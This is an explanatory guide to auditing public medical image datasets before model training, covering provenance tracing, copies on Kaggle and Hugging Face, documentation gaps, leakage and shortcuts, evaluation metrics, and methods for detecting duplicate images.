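# Auditing and documenting public medical image datasets before training models on them

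## What can be wrong with a public medical image dataset before training

A public medical image dataset is a set of X-rays, scans or photographs with diagnostic labels that outside researchers can download, openly or after registration. Researchers use these datasets to train models, which here means programs, mostly neural networks, that learn from labelled examples to label new images. They also use them to compare models, so a fault in a popular dataset can affect many published scores. An audit is a set of checks that a team runs on a dataset before training its intended model, to decide whether to use, repair, restrict or reject the data.

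Most of the faults that auditors look for arise from the ordinary steps of collecting patients' images and preparing them for download. MIMIC-CXR is a useful example because *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) documents nearly every step. The dataset contains 377,110 chest X-rays from 65,379 patients who came to a Boston emergency department.

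### From the scanner to a public copy

A dataset can have acquisition bias, which is a link between the label and the method, place or equipment used to make the image. For example, a patient who can stand usually has an X-ray taken in front of a fixed detector, while a very ill patient may need a portable machine at the bedside. The way the image was made is therefore tied to how sick the patient was. A third of the MIMIC-CXR images come from portable examinations.

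The machine also writes text into the picture itself, such as the patient's orientation, the time and sometimes a name. It then sends the file to the hospital's image archive in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. A DICOM file holds the pixels and a header, which is a list of numbered fields such as the patient's name, the examination date and the number of rows and columns. JPEG and PNG files have much shorter headers, which still give the width and height.

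Before releasing a dataset, the hospital has to remove whatever identifies the patients. Johnson and colleagues replaced each patient's number with a random one and shifted each patient's dates into the years 2100 to 2200. This preserves the intervals between a patient's X-rays but hides the actual years, so an outside auditor cannot check whether the mix of patients changed from one year to the next. Software then searched the pixels for text and painted black boxes over anything that might identify someone. Two reviewers checked each of 6,900 X-rays by hand and found no identifying text left.

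Text that posed no privacy risk stayed in the images, including ward names such as "MICU" (medical intensive care unit). Pneumonia is common in intensive care, so a model could use the ward name to predict it. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025) lists location markers among the features that models have used to predict pneumonia.

Other teams had more trouble at this step. DICOM has a header field that flags text in the pixels, but *A pediatric wrist trauma X-ray dataset (GRAZPEDWRI-DX) for machine learning* reports that the flag was routinely wrong in its files. Text-recognition software was not reliable enough either, so the team looked at every image and masked 97 by hand. Curators can also remove too much. The team behind *PediCXR*, a dataset of children's chest X-rays, kept only a short list of header fields, including sex, age, rows and columns. If a curator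 deletes the scanner model, users of the dataset can't test whether the scanner predicts the diagnosis.

DICOM is awkward for people outside radiology, so dataset makers often convert the images to a common format. In *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019), Johnson, Pollard and colleagues rescaled each image's pixel values to the range 0 to 255, inverted the images whose header called for it, spread out the grey levels to raise contrast, and saved the result with JPEG compression, which permanently discards some detail. This probably does little to favour one diagnosis over another if every image gets the same treatment. But if someone exports the cancers with one tool and the normal images with another, the width or sharpness of a file can reveal the diagnosis. In *Label leakage through file headers* (2026), Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi found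 that no image in the suspicious categories of one public mammography dataset had the same pixel dimensions as any normal one.

The labels, which are the answers the model should learn to give, can also have problems. The most reliable labels come from biopsy, where a pathologist examines tissue, as in the Chinese Mammography Database (CMMD). But doctors order biopsies mainly for patients they already suspect have disease, and 70% of the labelled breasts in CMMD are malignant, a far higher share than in any screening programme. Expert readers can label any image, but they cost money and do not always agree. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues report that readers differ little on large, mostly healthy organs and more on small structures such as lung nodules.

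The labeling method that takes the least work is to extract labels from reports that radiologists have already written. For MIMIC-CXR, Johnson and colleagues ran two programs that search each report for mentions of a disease and classify them as positive, negative or uncertain. A radiologist writes the report knowing why the patient came in and what earlier images showed, so the label may depend on information that isn't in the image. Many labels are also uncertain. For pneumonia, the training data has 17,789 uncertain studies and 15,769 positive ones (a study is the set of images that goes with one report). Anyone who reuses the data has to decide how to label the uncertain studies, so two teams can end up with different labels for the same images. In *RoentMod*, a project on editing chest X-rays by computer, researchers counted every uncertain label as negative.

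The finished files go to a repository, such as PhysioNet for MIMIC-CXR. To get access to MIMIC-CXR, users must register, complete a course on research with human subjects and agree not to share the data. The dataset has a folder for each patient, and a separate file links every image to its study and patient.

Copying a dataset can destroy much of that order. The agreement for MIMIC-CXR forbids copies, so the example for this last step is a set of brain scans. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) examines a widely used brain-tumour dataset on Kaggle, a website where users can post their own datasets. The uploader had merged three older datasets. One of them contains 3,064 image slices from only 233 patients and gives a patient number for each slice, but the Kaggle version omits those numbers. The tumour-free images come almost entirely from a different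 source than the tumour images, so a file's origin is a clue to the diagnosis. *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024) points out that copies often omit the patient's sex and the licence as well. Such reuse is common. *Dataset Collections* (2026) compared 253 public datasets of 3D scans and found that 136 overlapped at least partly with another.

### Training, validation and test sets

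A team normally divides its images into three sets: a training set that the model learns from, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model and adjusting settings, and a test set, kept for the end, for estimating how the finished model would do on new patients. Half of the studies in the *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies*, which covers neural networks for cancer diagnosis, documented two sets or fewer. Some of their results may therefore come from images already used to choose or even train the model.

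The word "validation" causes confusion because many doctors use it for the final test. Tejani and Klontzas (2024) therefore discourage it in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*. They prefer "internal testing" for a test on held-out images from the same data and "external testing" for a test on a completely separate dataset, such as one from another hospital.

MIMIC-CXR comes already split by patient, with 64,586 for training, 500 for validation and 293 for testing. These add up to the full 65,379, so no patient is in two sets. However, the dataset's creators chose the test patients to cover rare findings well, and 98% of them have at least one finding, compared with 68% of the training patients. A score on the test set therefore does not measure how well a model would perform on typical emergency department patients.

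### Leakage and shortcuts

A test score estimates performance on new patients only if the test images are new to the model. Leakage is information that the model gets in training or testing but would not have for a new patient. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 research fields and sorted the errors into eight types. One type is repeated records. Another is dependence between training and test records, most obviously when both contain the same people. Researchers can also cause leakage in a sound dataset by using the test set to pick the best model.

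Suppose a test set has 100 images, 30 of which are copies of training images. The model gets 80% of unfamiliar images right, so it gets 56 of the other 70, and it gets all 30 copies right because it has memorised them. Its score is 86%, six points above its accuracy on unfamiliar images. If it has not memorised the copies, and they are no easier than the rest, it scores about 80%, the same as it would without them.

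A shortcut is a non-diagnostic feature that lets a model predict the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts slightly differently, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions such as real-world use. Suppose a dataset has 500 scans from a cancer centre, 450 of them malignant, and 500 from a general hospital, 50 of them malignant. The hospitals use different scanners, each of which leaves a faint pattern of noise in the image. A model that uses this noise to label every cancer centre scan malignant and every general hospital scan benign is right on 900 of the 1,000 scans. At a third hospital with a single scanner, it might well give every patient the same answer. Removing duplicates and keeping each patient's scans within either the training set or the test set would not expose the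 problem, because both sets would still contain scans from both hospitals.

### AUC and balanced accuracy

Plain accuracy, the share of correct answers, can mislead when one class is rare. If 95 of 100 patients are healthy, a model that calls everyone healthy is 95% accurate but finds no disease. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers within each class, averaged across the classes. This model is right for 100% of the healthy patients and 0% of the sick ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing would give. With four classes, guessing gives 25%.

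Most models give each image a score rather than a yes or no. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The sick patient scores higher in five of them (all but 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tie counts as half, so a feature with the same value for every image has an AUC of exactly 0.5.

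Calculating balanced accuracy from those scores requires a cut-off. At 0.5, the model correctly classifies one of the two sick patients and two of the three healthy ones, for a balanced accuracy of 58%. At 0.35, it correctly classifies both sick patients and still two of the healthy ones, for a balanced accuracy of 83%. The AUC is 0.83 in both cases. The two measures can differ considerably for the same model, so readers should not compare an AUC from one paper with a balanced accuracy from another.

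### Why the checks come before training

A flawed dataset often produces very good scores. Toufah and colleagues found the problem in their mammography data while preparing to compare quantum and classical models. They expect that every model would have scored near AUC 1.0 if they had not checked the files first. Another laboratory could have reproduced these scores, but they would not have measured how well the models detect cancer.

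A model can score highly on the Kaggle brain-tumour dataset without necessarily recognising tumours. Vangala and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only file properties, such as dimensions, file size and compression settings. It distinguished tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. ResNet-50, a standard neural network that they trained on the images themselves, reached 0.967. That score fits a model that recognises where a file came from about as well as one that recognises tumours. It does not prove that the network used a shortcut, because the network received resized pixels and never had access to the file properties. The team also trained each network three times from different random starts. The scores on the full four-class task hardly changed, but that consistency does not show what the networks had learned to recognise.

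One problem with training first and cleaning up afterwards is that the score may not change. On versions of this dataset, Vangala and colleagues saw almost no change after removing duplicates from the test set, while Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, saw accuracy fall by about four points on test images free of both duplicates and shared patients. Another problem is that people who have already seen a good result are poor judges of what should count against it. Before they tested CMMD, Toufah and colleagues wrote down a stopping point, an AUC of 0.60 for any test that uses only non-diagnostic information. For another dataset, they decided only after seeing the results to apply that limit to the average over 20 splits of the data rather than to a single split, and they acknowledge that the verdict depends on that choice.

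### The order of an audit and its outcomes

The checks build on one another, and the cheap ones come early where possible.

| Check | What the auditor finds out | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where images and labels came from, and which older datasets are inside | It tells the auditor where to search for copies |
| Duplicates | Which images repeat, within the dataset or across datasets | A match with an original release can restore lost patient numbers |
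| Patients | Which images belong to the same person | Later tests need a patient-level split, with all of a person's images on one side |
| Acquisition | Whether file properties, scanner or hospital predict the label | It takes minutes and can end the audit |
| Labels | How often labels are wrong or uncertain | It may need paid expert time |
| Coverage | Which patient groups are present, and for how many patients anyone recorded this | Patient counts are unreliable until repeats are gone |
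| Record | What the team checked, found and decided | The auditor takes notes throughout and completes the datasheet, a structured description of the dataset, last |

The order is for convenience, and an auditor will sometimes have to go back, for example when a cluster of duplicates suggests that the documentation left out a source.

It is reasonable to use a dataset unchanged when the checks find nothing that matters for the question being studied. Repair means removing the fault and keeping the rest, as Asare did by screening every image for duplicates before training and grouping the validation data by patient where patient numbers could be recovered. Some faults remain after an attempted repair. When Toufah and colleagues resized all the mammograms in their first dataset to a common size, differences in texture still predicted the class with an AUC of about 0.85, and they dropped the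 dataset from their comparison. Such a rejection applies only to a particular purpose, since images that are useless for measuring cancer detection might still be suitable for testing software that finds the outline of the breast.

Restriction means keeping only part of a dataset or limiting the questions that a team may ask of it. CMMD has two parts. In one, 98% of the breasts are malignant, so Toufah and colleagues kept only the other, which is nearly balanced. That part passed both planned tests. They later found that the serial number in each patient's identifier, on its own, predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.99, because the records were ordered in long runs of the same diagnosis. A model given only pixels has no access to that number, and nobody has tested whether anything in the images follows the same order. The team still withdrew the part of a separate benchmark that relied on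 those records.

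## Tracing where the images came from

An audit starts by finding out who made the images and labels, and which version of the dataset the team has downloaded. The files alone often don't show this. Since 2023, for example, more than a dozen papers have reported using several sets of fingerprint images from Kaggle to train models that predict blood type. According to Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026), researchers in Australia found that all these fingerprints appear to come from one older dataset, the Sokoto Coventry Fingerprint Dataset, which has no information about blood type. If they are right, someone added the blood types later, and the original dataset doesn't support them. Anyone who had looked up that dataset could have seen the problem before training a model.

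### Finding the original release

The original release is the version published by the people who collected the images, often with a paper. To find it, an auditor follows each paper, web address and dataset name on the download page back to someone who describes getting images from patients. A useful description identifies the hospital, the period, the equipment and the people who supplied the labels. If the download page names no source, the auditor can search for the file names, the class names and the exact number of images, because uploaders may leave them unchanged.

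A reverse image search, which finds web pages showing the same picture, can help trace photographs. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes a Kaggle folder called "droopy", which a team used to train a model to detect strokes from faces. The uploader described it as 1,024 images of different patients. Adrian Barnett and Alexander Gibson of the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) ran reverse image searches and found that many of the pictures showed Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that is not caused by a stroke. The folder also contained photographs of infants and several of Sylvester Stallone. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, especially for X-rays and scans, because search engines can't index files that users must register to download.

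A copy's title can also be misleading. The Automated Cardiac Diagnosis Challenge (ACDC) released MRI scans of the heart, and an unrelated project with a similar abbreviation, ACDC-LungHP, released microscope images of lung tissue. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues report in *Copycats* that a Kaggle dataset titled "ACDC lung" contains the heart scans. They also found ten copies of PAD-UFES-20, a dataset of skin photographs, and one of the copies included images from a different skin dataset. Opening a few dozen images from each folder would reveal the heart scans but might well miss the added skin images.

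### Comparing the copy with the original

Once an auditor has found the original release, the next step is to compare it with the download. The number of images is easiest to compare, preferably for each class and each patient as well as in total. If the counts match but the copy takes up a tenth of the storage space, someone has probably shrunk the images or compressed them more heavily.

Checksums, short codes that a program calculates from the contents of a file, give a much stricter comparison. With a standard method such as SHA-256, two files with the same checksum are almost certainly identical, and changing one pixel or header field produces a different checksum. Repositories such as PhysioNet and Zenodo list checksums beside their files. Comparing individual images after unpacking is best, because two people who compress the same folder can produce different archive files.

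Suppose a paper describes 10,000 images from 2,500 patients, and a team's download has 10,400 files. The checksums of 9,200 files match those of original images. Another 800 have the same names as original images but different checksums, so someone has probably re-saved or edited them, which a file count alone wouldn't show. The remaining 400 match no original by name or checksum. They could belong to a later version of the dataset or come from another hospital. The team can copy the patient numbers for the 9,200 files from the original release, and for the 800 after comparing the pictures to confirm that the names are right. If it can't explain the other 400, it can drop them and lose less than 4% of the data.

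This comparison fails if the uploader converted every image to another format, because none of the checksums will match even if the pictures look the same. The auditor then has to compare the pictures themselves.

### Copies on Kaggle and Hugging Face

Anyone can post a dataset on Hugging Face or Kaggle, including one that somebody else made. To see how this affects medical data, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues took the ten most cited medical datasets in Papers with Code, an index of machine-learning research, and ten datasets each of ordinary pictures and text. For each dataset, they recorded where the original was stored, its licence and terms of use, and whether copies existed elsewhere. They also used the two websites' data interfaces to extract whatever documentation uploaders had filled in.

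They then examined skin images from the ISIC archive, which supplied a series of competitions on detecting melanoma between 2016 and 2020. The original competition datasets take up 38 GB. In May 2024, Kaggle had 640 datasets explicitly related to ISIC, with a total size of 2.35 TB, about 62 times as much. Hugging Face had another 27. Some uploaders had cropped the images or added outlines of the lesions. Several versions with about 13,000 downloads omitted the original source or the licence. Someone who reads that a team used "the ISIC dataset from Kaggle" therefore can't tell which images the team used. The original datasets are also confusing, because each competition used a new selection from the archive that could overlap with earlier ones.

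The same researchers also looked beyond skin images and found 350 Kaggle datasets related to BraTS, a series of brain-tumour scans, and 24 related to INbreast, a mammography dataset. One INbreast uploader described the upload as a backup.

Fewer than half of the ten original medical datasets came with a licence. Papers with Code listed a Creative Commons licence for DRIVE, a set of photographs of the retina, but DRIVE's creators told the researchers they had never specified one. Some of the other unlicensed datasets have terms of use. Users of CheXpert, a large chest X-ray dataset from Stanford, must agree to use it for research, and fastMRI has a sharing agreement. An auditor should read the terms on the original site rather than rely on the licence field of a copy, because an uploader can't grant rights that the original owner withheld. If a dataset combines several others, each one's terms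 apply to its own images. ISIC datasets, for instance, have different licences, and some forbid commercial use.

The researchers also checked for persistent identifiers, usually DOIs, which are permanent codes that still lead to a dataset if its web page moves. HAM10000, a skin dataset, and MIMIC-CXR both have one, but many other datasets sit on university or personal web pages that could disappear. Zenodo gives each version of a dataset its own DOI, plus one that always leads to the newest version, so a team should cite the DOI of the version it used. A dataset with a DOI can still have incomplete documentation. MedMNIST, a set of small medical images in a standard format, is on Zenodo, but *Copycats* notes that it does not include patients' age and sex, the scanners used, or which images belong to the same patient.

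Missing patient IDs affect later checks the most. Six of the ten original medical datasets clearly gave a patient ID for each case. The researchers could not easily tell whether the copies did, because the IDs may be anywhere in the files and an auditor often has to download the whole dataset to look for them. They also found a version of MIMIC-CXR on Hugging Face with no documentation or reference to the original, although MIMIC-CXR's agreement forbids sharing the dataset.

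Kaggle ranks search results using a usability score, which depends partly on how many description fields the uploader has filled in. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found that an uploader could score highly while giving the source only as "uses internet sources", so a high score is no substitute for tracing the source. They studied a small number of very popular datasets and did not ask either company for its view. The ISIC counts are more than two years old, but they still show auditors how many versions can exist under one name.

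### What dataset makers write down

Even the original release of a dataset may not contain the information an auditor needs. In *Assessing the documentation of publicly available medical image and signal datasets*, Galanty, Luitse and colleagues (2024) measured how much the original documentation contains, using a questionnaire they built called BEAMRAD. Its 45 items, in 11 sections, cover why and by whom a dataset was made, where and when the data were collected, who the patients were, which equipment the hospitals used, how experts labelled the data, what is missing and what errors are likely.

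They applied it to 37 datasets released between January 2019 and June 2023. Fifteen contain MRI scans and five contain photographs of the back of the eye, all from Grand Challenge, a website for image-analysis competitions. The other 17, from PhysioNet, contain electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity and are not images. For each item, the researchers calculated the share of datasets that documented it, excluding those to which the item did not apply.

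| Item | Share of datasets that documented it |
|---|---|
| Reason for making the dataset | 95% |
| Place of collection | 92% |
| Equipment | 86% |
| Agreement on how people may use the data | 86% |
| Ethics approval | 76% |
| Reason for a new version | 64% |
| Patient characteristics, such as age and sex | 59% |
| Dates of collection | 46% |
| Written instructions for the people who labelled the data | 26% |
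| Limitations of the dataset | 19% |
| Method of removing patients' identities | 19% |
| Missing data | 14% |

Dataset makers usually explain the purpose of their work and where they did it, but often omit details that would help someone find faults, such as collection dates, which fewer than half of the datasets gave. If two datasets come from the same hospital but from different years, they can't contain the same scans, though some patients may have come back. If the years overlap or are missing, an auditor has to search both datasets for repeats.

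Four of the MRI datasets had more than one version, and only one of the four came with an explanation of what had changed. With the other three, a team using an old version would not know whether the update had corrected labels, added patients or only renamed files.

These figures probably overstate what a typical user will find. Galanty and colleagues excluded datasets made by combining earlier ones, a process in which more details can be lost. They also recorded whether information was present, but not whether it was true. The choice of repository may matter less than it seems. *Copycats* praises PhysioNet because its editors check new submissions and can return incomplete ones, but Galanty and colleagues found no specific PhysioNet guidelines for describing a dataset. Only 30% of the datasets in their study, which included some from PhysioNet, came with information about who had acquired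 the data.

### The COVID-19 chest X-ray datasets

A dataset collection is a large dataset assembled from existing ones, and its parts can be hard to trace. The chest X-rays that researchers gathered early in the COVID-19 pandemic are an example. In *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias*, Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues (2021) found 112 public datasets through a dataset search engine, but only three had enough documentation to assess them for bias. Most of the others either had no information about the patients or were what the reviewers call remixes, meaning copies or combinations of other datasets, and most were on Kaggle. The reviewers also found 64 datasets by searching research papers for the ones they used. Nine of these had enough documentation, including the same three.

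Hardly anyone used those nine datasets. The reviewers identified 201 peer-reviewed papers that referred to COVID-19 X-ray datasets, and only one of the nine, the least well documented, appeared in more than two of them. 68% of the papers referred to a dataset that Joseph Cohen and colleagues compiled from published case reports, and about a third referred to remixes. Doctors had published many of the case reports to teach other radiologists, so the cases tended to be ones that someone found interesting, not a fair sample of patients.

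Timing explains some of this. The Cohen dataset was available by April 2020, while none of the nine appeared in the papers before November 2020, and the reviewers' search ended in March 2021. Early teams had few good alternatives, but they could have checked which datasets overlapped, and some evidently did not. Two teams, Albahli and Albattah, and Ismael and Şengür, combined the Cohen dataset with a Kaggle dataset that contained the same cases. Gomes and colleagues trained a model on the Cohen dataset and validated it on a Hannover set of 243 images, which the Cohen dataset already included.

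Even a modest overlap between collections of datasets can affect much of a test set. Suppose one collection contains sources A and B, another contains B and C, and each source has 1,000 images. A team that merges the two collections has 4,000 files but only 3,000 different images. It then puts a random 80% of the files in the training set and the rest in the test set. On average, 400 of the 800 test files come from source B, and 320 of those, or 40% of the test set, have an identical copy in the training set. The team could have prevented this by listing the sources of both collections before merging them.

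Tracing the sources can also show that groups of patients differ in ways that have nothing to do with the disease. Many teams took their X-rays of people without COVID-19 from a dataset from Guangzhou, China, in which every patient was a child aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were mostly adults. A model could therefore do well by telling children from adults, and nobody could see this from the name of a merged dataset. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues know of no method that can correct the problem during training when every patient with the disease is an adult and every patient without it is a child.

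One recommendation for combining datasets is to download each part from its original source, list the images taken from each source and explain why they belong together. This is more work than downloading a ready-made collection, but it prevents accidental double counting and keeps the original documentation with the images. If the ready-made collection is the only practical option, an auditor can still record each dataset's version, number of images and licence, and do the same for the parts of any dataset that is itself a collection.

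### Faults that researchers find after release

Some of the most useful information about a dataset appears years after its release, often in papers by people who had no part in making it. These people may find wrong labels or a shortcut, or add new labels. The original download page often does not mention this. The makers of CheXpert released it without a datasheet, and when some of them later helped write one, nobody linked it from the dataset's page. The website for LIDC-IDRI, a set of chest CT scans, marks errors and updated labels in red text, which anyone using a copy would not see.

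Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues propose a remedy in *In the Picture*, a living review (one that its authors keep updating) that links datasets to later findings about them. A main paper links to shorter documents about individual datasets, each with its own DOI. A searchable database records how each later work relates to a dataset, for instance whether it only uses the data or extends it with new labels. A user could look up CheXpert and find the later datasheet, extra annotations and evidence of shortcuts in one place.

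The first version is a demonstration. It links 16 datasets to 24 later findings or additions, all concerning skin images or chest X-rays, so a dataset missing from it may still have problems. It also depends on volunteers, and nobody is responsible yet for checking what they submit. For now, an auditor also needs to check the original page for corrections and search the papers that cite the dataset for words such as "duplicates", "label errors" and "shortcut". It helps to compare the date of each correction with the download date, because the team's files won't include later corrections.

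### When the source stays unknown

Sometimes the source of a dataset can't be traced. The best-studied recent example involves tables of patient data and not images, but the problem is the same. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two popular Kaggle datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes, in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*. They assessed both using nine questions about the origin of data from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting models that predict patients' health. According to QUT (2026), both datasets scored zero out of nine, and nobody had documented when, where, why or how the data were collected.

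Retraction Watch reports that the two tables also contained thousands of repeated patient records and very few missing values, although real hospital data usually have gaps. The researchers could not verify that either dataset was authentic, but these oddities do not prove that someone invented the numbers. The researchers found 125 studies that had built prediction models from the two datasets. There was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cited another. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* adds that developers had built 11 more into computer or phone tools, and that two stroke calculators were still online.

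Several of the studies named a source for the stroke data, but their accounts can't all be right. Two mentioned clinics in Bangladesh, while another mentioned electronic health records from the consulting firm McKinsey. An auditor should therefore not accept a statement of origin from a paper that reuses a dataset unless it leads to someone who collected the data. Wide use of a dataset doesn't establish its origin either. When Gibson and Barnett publicly questioned one of the papers, an author replied by citing 25 other articles that had used the same data. The journal later retracted the paper because its authors could not provide information about the data's origin or accuracy.

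By July 2026, journals had retracted seven articles that used the two datasets. A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the datasets did not break the company's rules. Kaggle allows synthetic data and relies on uploaders to describe what they upload, so a dataset's presence on the site does not show whether it describes real patients. The spokesperson said synthetic data is suitable for testing methods but not as primary evidence for medical research.

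A team that can't find the source of an image dataset should first write to the uploader and to the makers of any known dataset that the images resemble. If nobody can explain where the images came from, the safest decision is to reject the dataset for any study that makes claims about patients. If the team can trace part of the dataset, it can keep that part and discard the rest. Gibson and colleagues also recommend that nobody use an existing model to make decisions about patient care if it is based solely on unreliable data.

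Images of unknown origin can arguably still serve uses that make no claim about patients, such as teaching or checking that a program runs. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues also argue that data unfit for training a diagnostic tool may be adequate for pre-training, in which a model learns general features of images before learning its task. They add that the team must test the finished model on suitable external data. This is hard to do when the origin of the pre-training images is unknown, because they may include copies of the test images. The team would have to search for such copies first, and it would still need permission to use the images.

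A dataset can have a known source and still be unacceptable. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks* describes one such case. A retired engineer downloaded photographs of children from websites about autism and posted them on Kaggle, and researchers used them to train models to identify autistic children from their faces. The collection lacked consent and verification of the children's diagnoses. Springer Nature retracted five of the papers and planned to retract 33 more.

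## Finding duplicate images

Once a team knows where its images came from, it can look for duplicates within the dataset and between it and any other dataset it plans to use. Two records are exact duplicates if their image content is identical, even if their file names or headers differ. They are near-duplicates if they contain the same picture or scan but differ by resizing, cropping, compression or similar processing.

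Methods for finding duplicates range from strict to loose, and an auditor usually needs both kinds. Strict methods almost never match two different images, but they miss altered copies. Loose methods find more of the altered copies but may also match scans of different people, because healthy brains look much alike.

### Checksums and pixel hashes

The strictest method compares the checksums of whole files, but one changed header field is enough to hide a copy.

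Hashing the decoded pixels avoids that problem. The program opens each image, ignores the header and calculates a hash, which is a code like a checksum, from the brightness values alone, so it can match a PNG file to a TIFF file of the same picture. Asare did this for the Kaggle brain-tumour dataset after converting every image to a single grey channel. The conversion matters because 98.3% of the files store the same grey picture three times, as red, green and blue, and the rest use other formats. The hashes revealed 288 groups of identical images containing 626 images in total, so 338 were surplus copies.

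A pixel hash misses any copy whose brightness values have changed. Saving an image as a JPEG usually shifts many of these values slightly, and resizing changes the number of pixels. The hashes will then be completely different, even though the images may look the same to a person.

### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is a code that changes little when the picture changes little. To calculate one common kind, the difference hash, a program shrinks the image to nine columns and eight rows of grey pixels. It then records a 1 for each pixel that is brighter than the one to its right and a 0 for each that isn't. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give 64 bits.

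The Hamming distance between two hashes is the number of positions at which they differ. For example, the short hashes 10110010 and 10010011 differ in the third and eighth positions, so their distance is 2. With 64-bit hashes, a common rule is to treat two images as duplicates if the distance is 5 or less.

Compression, resizing and even changes in brightness rarely alter more than a few bits of a perceptual hash, so comparing hashes finds most copies changed in these ways. It usually misses mirrored, rotated or heavily cropped copies, because the edges in the image have moved. False matches can be a bigger problem with medical images. A brain scan shrunk to 72 pixels is little more than a bright oval on a dark background, which looks about the same for everyone.

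### Normalised cross-correlation

Normalised cross-correlation uses more of the picture. Vangala and colleagues shrank each image to 64 by 64 grey pixels, which leaves 4,096 brightness values. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the values of pixel i in two images, and ā and b̄ are the average values of the two images, the correlation is:

ρ = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[ Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)² ]

The correlation lies between −1 and 1. Subtracting the averages cancels an overall difference in brightness, and the division cancels a difference in contrast. Suppose an image has four pixels with the values 10, 20, 30 and 40. A copy with twice the contrast and some added brightness might have the values 30, 50, 70 and 90, and its correlation with the original is exactly 1. Swapping the original's middle two pixels gives 10, 30, 20 and 40, which has a correlation of 400/500, or 0.8, with the original.

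Correlation works well on copies that were resized or compressed as JPEGs, but like a perceptual hash it can miss flipped, rotated or cropped copies. Scans of the same body part from different patients often have correlations of about 0.9, so the threshold has to be close to 1. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of images. Comparing 1,600 test images with 5,600 training images takes about 9 million comparisons, which a computer can do in one matrix multiplication, but comparing 565,000 images with one another takes about 160 billion.

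### Learned embeddings and human review

The loosest method uses a neural network to turn each image into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, so that similar images tend to get similar lists. For each image, the auditor then looks up the images with the closest embeddings. If the network was trained to give flipped and cropped versions of a picture similar embeddings, this search can find copies that hashes and correlation miss.

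Searching for images with similar embeddings also returns many pairs that are similar for other reasons, such as two patients with the same disease or two images from the same hospital. Asare found a sign of this in networks trained to classify brain tumours. Given only the embedding of a tumour image, a simple classifier could tell which of two older datasets the image came from with 82% to 86% accuracy, compared with 71% for always guessing the larger dataset. Networks built for finding duplicates may behave differently, but a high similarity score can reflect a shared source.

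A person has to review the matches. Reviewers can view the two images side by side at the same size, or subtract one from the other, and look at details that differ between people, such as the folds of the brain or the branching of blood vessels. They can start with the most similar pairs and stop after a long run without a duplicate. Reviewers can also mistake neighbouring slices of one scan for duplicates. These are different images of the same patient and need a patient-level check.

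### Duplicates among 565,000 3D scans

For *Dataset Collections*, researchers at the German Cancer Research Center gathered 564,885 3D images from 1,034 public datasets. Of these, 782 came from OpenNeuro, a repository for brain research. The researchers counted those as one dataset when they mapped overlaps, which left 253.

The researchers used a 3D version of a perceptual hash. A program shrank each scan to a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 cells, found the median brightness, and recorded whether each of the 4,096 cells was above or below it. Doubling every brightness value in a scan also doubles the median, so the hash stays the same. They counted two scans as duplicates if their hashes differed in at most 100 bits, or 2.4% of the total. By comparison, a limit of 5 bits on a 64-bit hash allows 7.8%. To avoid 160 billion comparisons, they used an index that quickly finds each scan's likely nearest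 neighbours.

This search found 56,051 duplicate pairs, including 44,727 with identical hashes. The researchers found another 62,436 pairs by tracing reuse by hand and by adapting the method to particular datasets, for example by clipping extreme brightness values before hashing. The standard hash alone would have missed more than half of the 118,487 pairs found in total.

The number of surplus scans is much smaller than the number of pairs. For example, five copies of one scan form ten pairs, but only four are surplus. The duplicate pairs involved 64,888 scans. Keeping one scan from each group of duplicates removed 40,635 and left 524,250, a reduction of 7.2%. The 64,888 scans were therefore copies of about 24,000 different scans, with an average of 2.7 copies each.

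The copies behind the 7.2% reduction matter because they are concentrated in datasets that researchers often use together. The largest cluster of overlapping datasets had 107 members. It included LiTS, a set of liver scans that is also part of two larger collections, CT-ORG and AbdomenCT-1K. Those two collections can therefore share scans, even though neither is a copy of the other.

The researchers then checked 5,000 pairs by hand, each consisting of a scan and the closest match the search had returned. Of the 1,000 pairs within the 100-bit limit, 989 were real duplicates. Of the 4,000 pairs beyond it, 974 were also duplicates. The hash makes few false matches but misses many real ones, so the researchers call their count a lower bound. If the same error rate applies to all 56,051 pairs the hash found, about 600 are false, too few to make much difference.

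The check can't measure the total number of duplicates. The researchers sampled pairs according to their distance, so the 974 missed duplicates, 24% of the pairs beyond the limit, do not represent a share of all scans. Some may also be among the pairs the researchers found in other ways. Many were different reconstructions of one scan, made from the same raw data with different settings, or different contrast phases, images taken at different times after an injection of dye. An auditor could reasonably count contrast phases as patient overlap rather than duplication.

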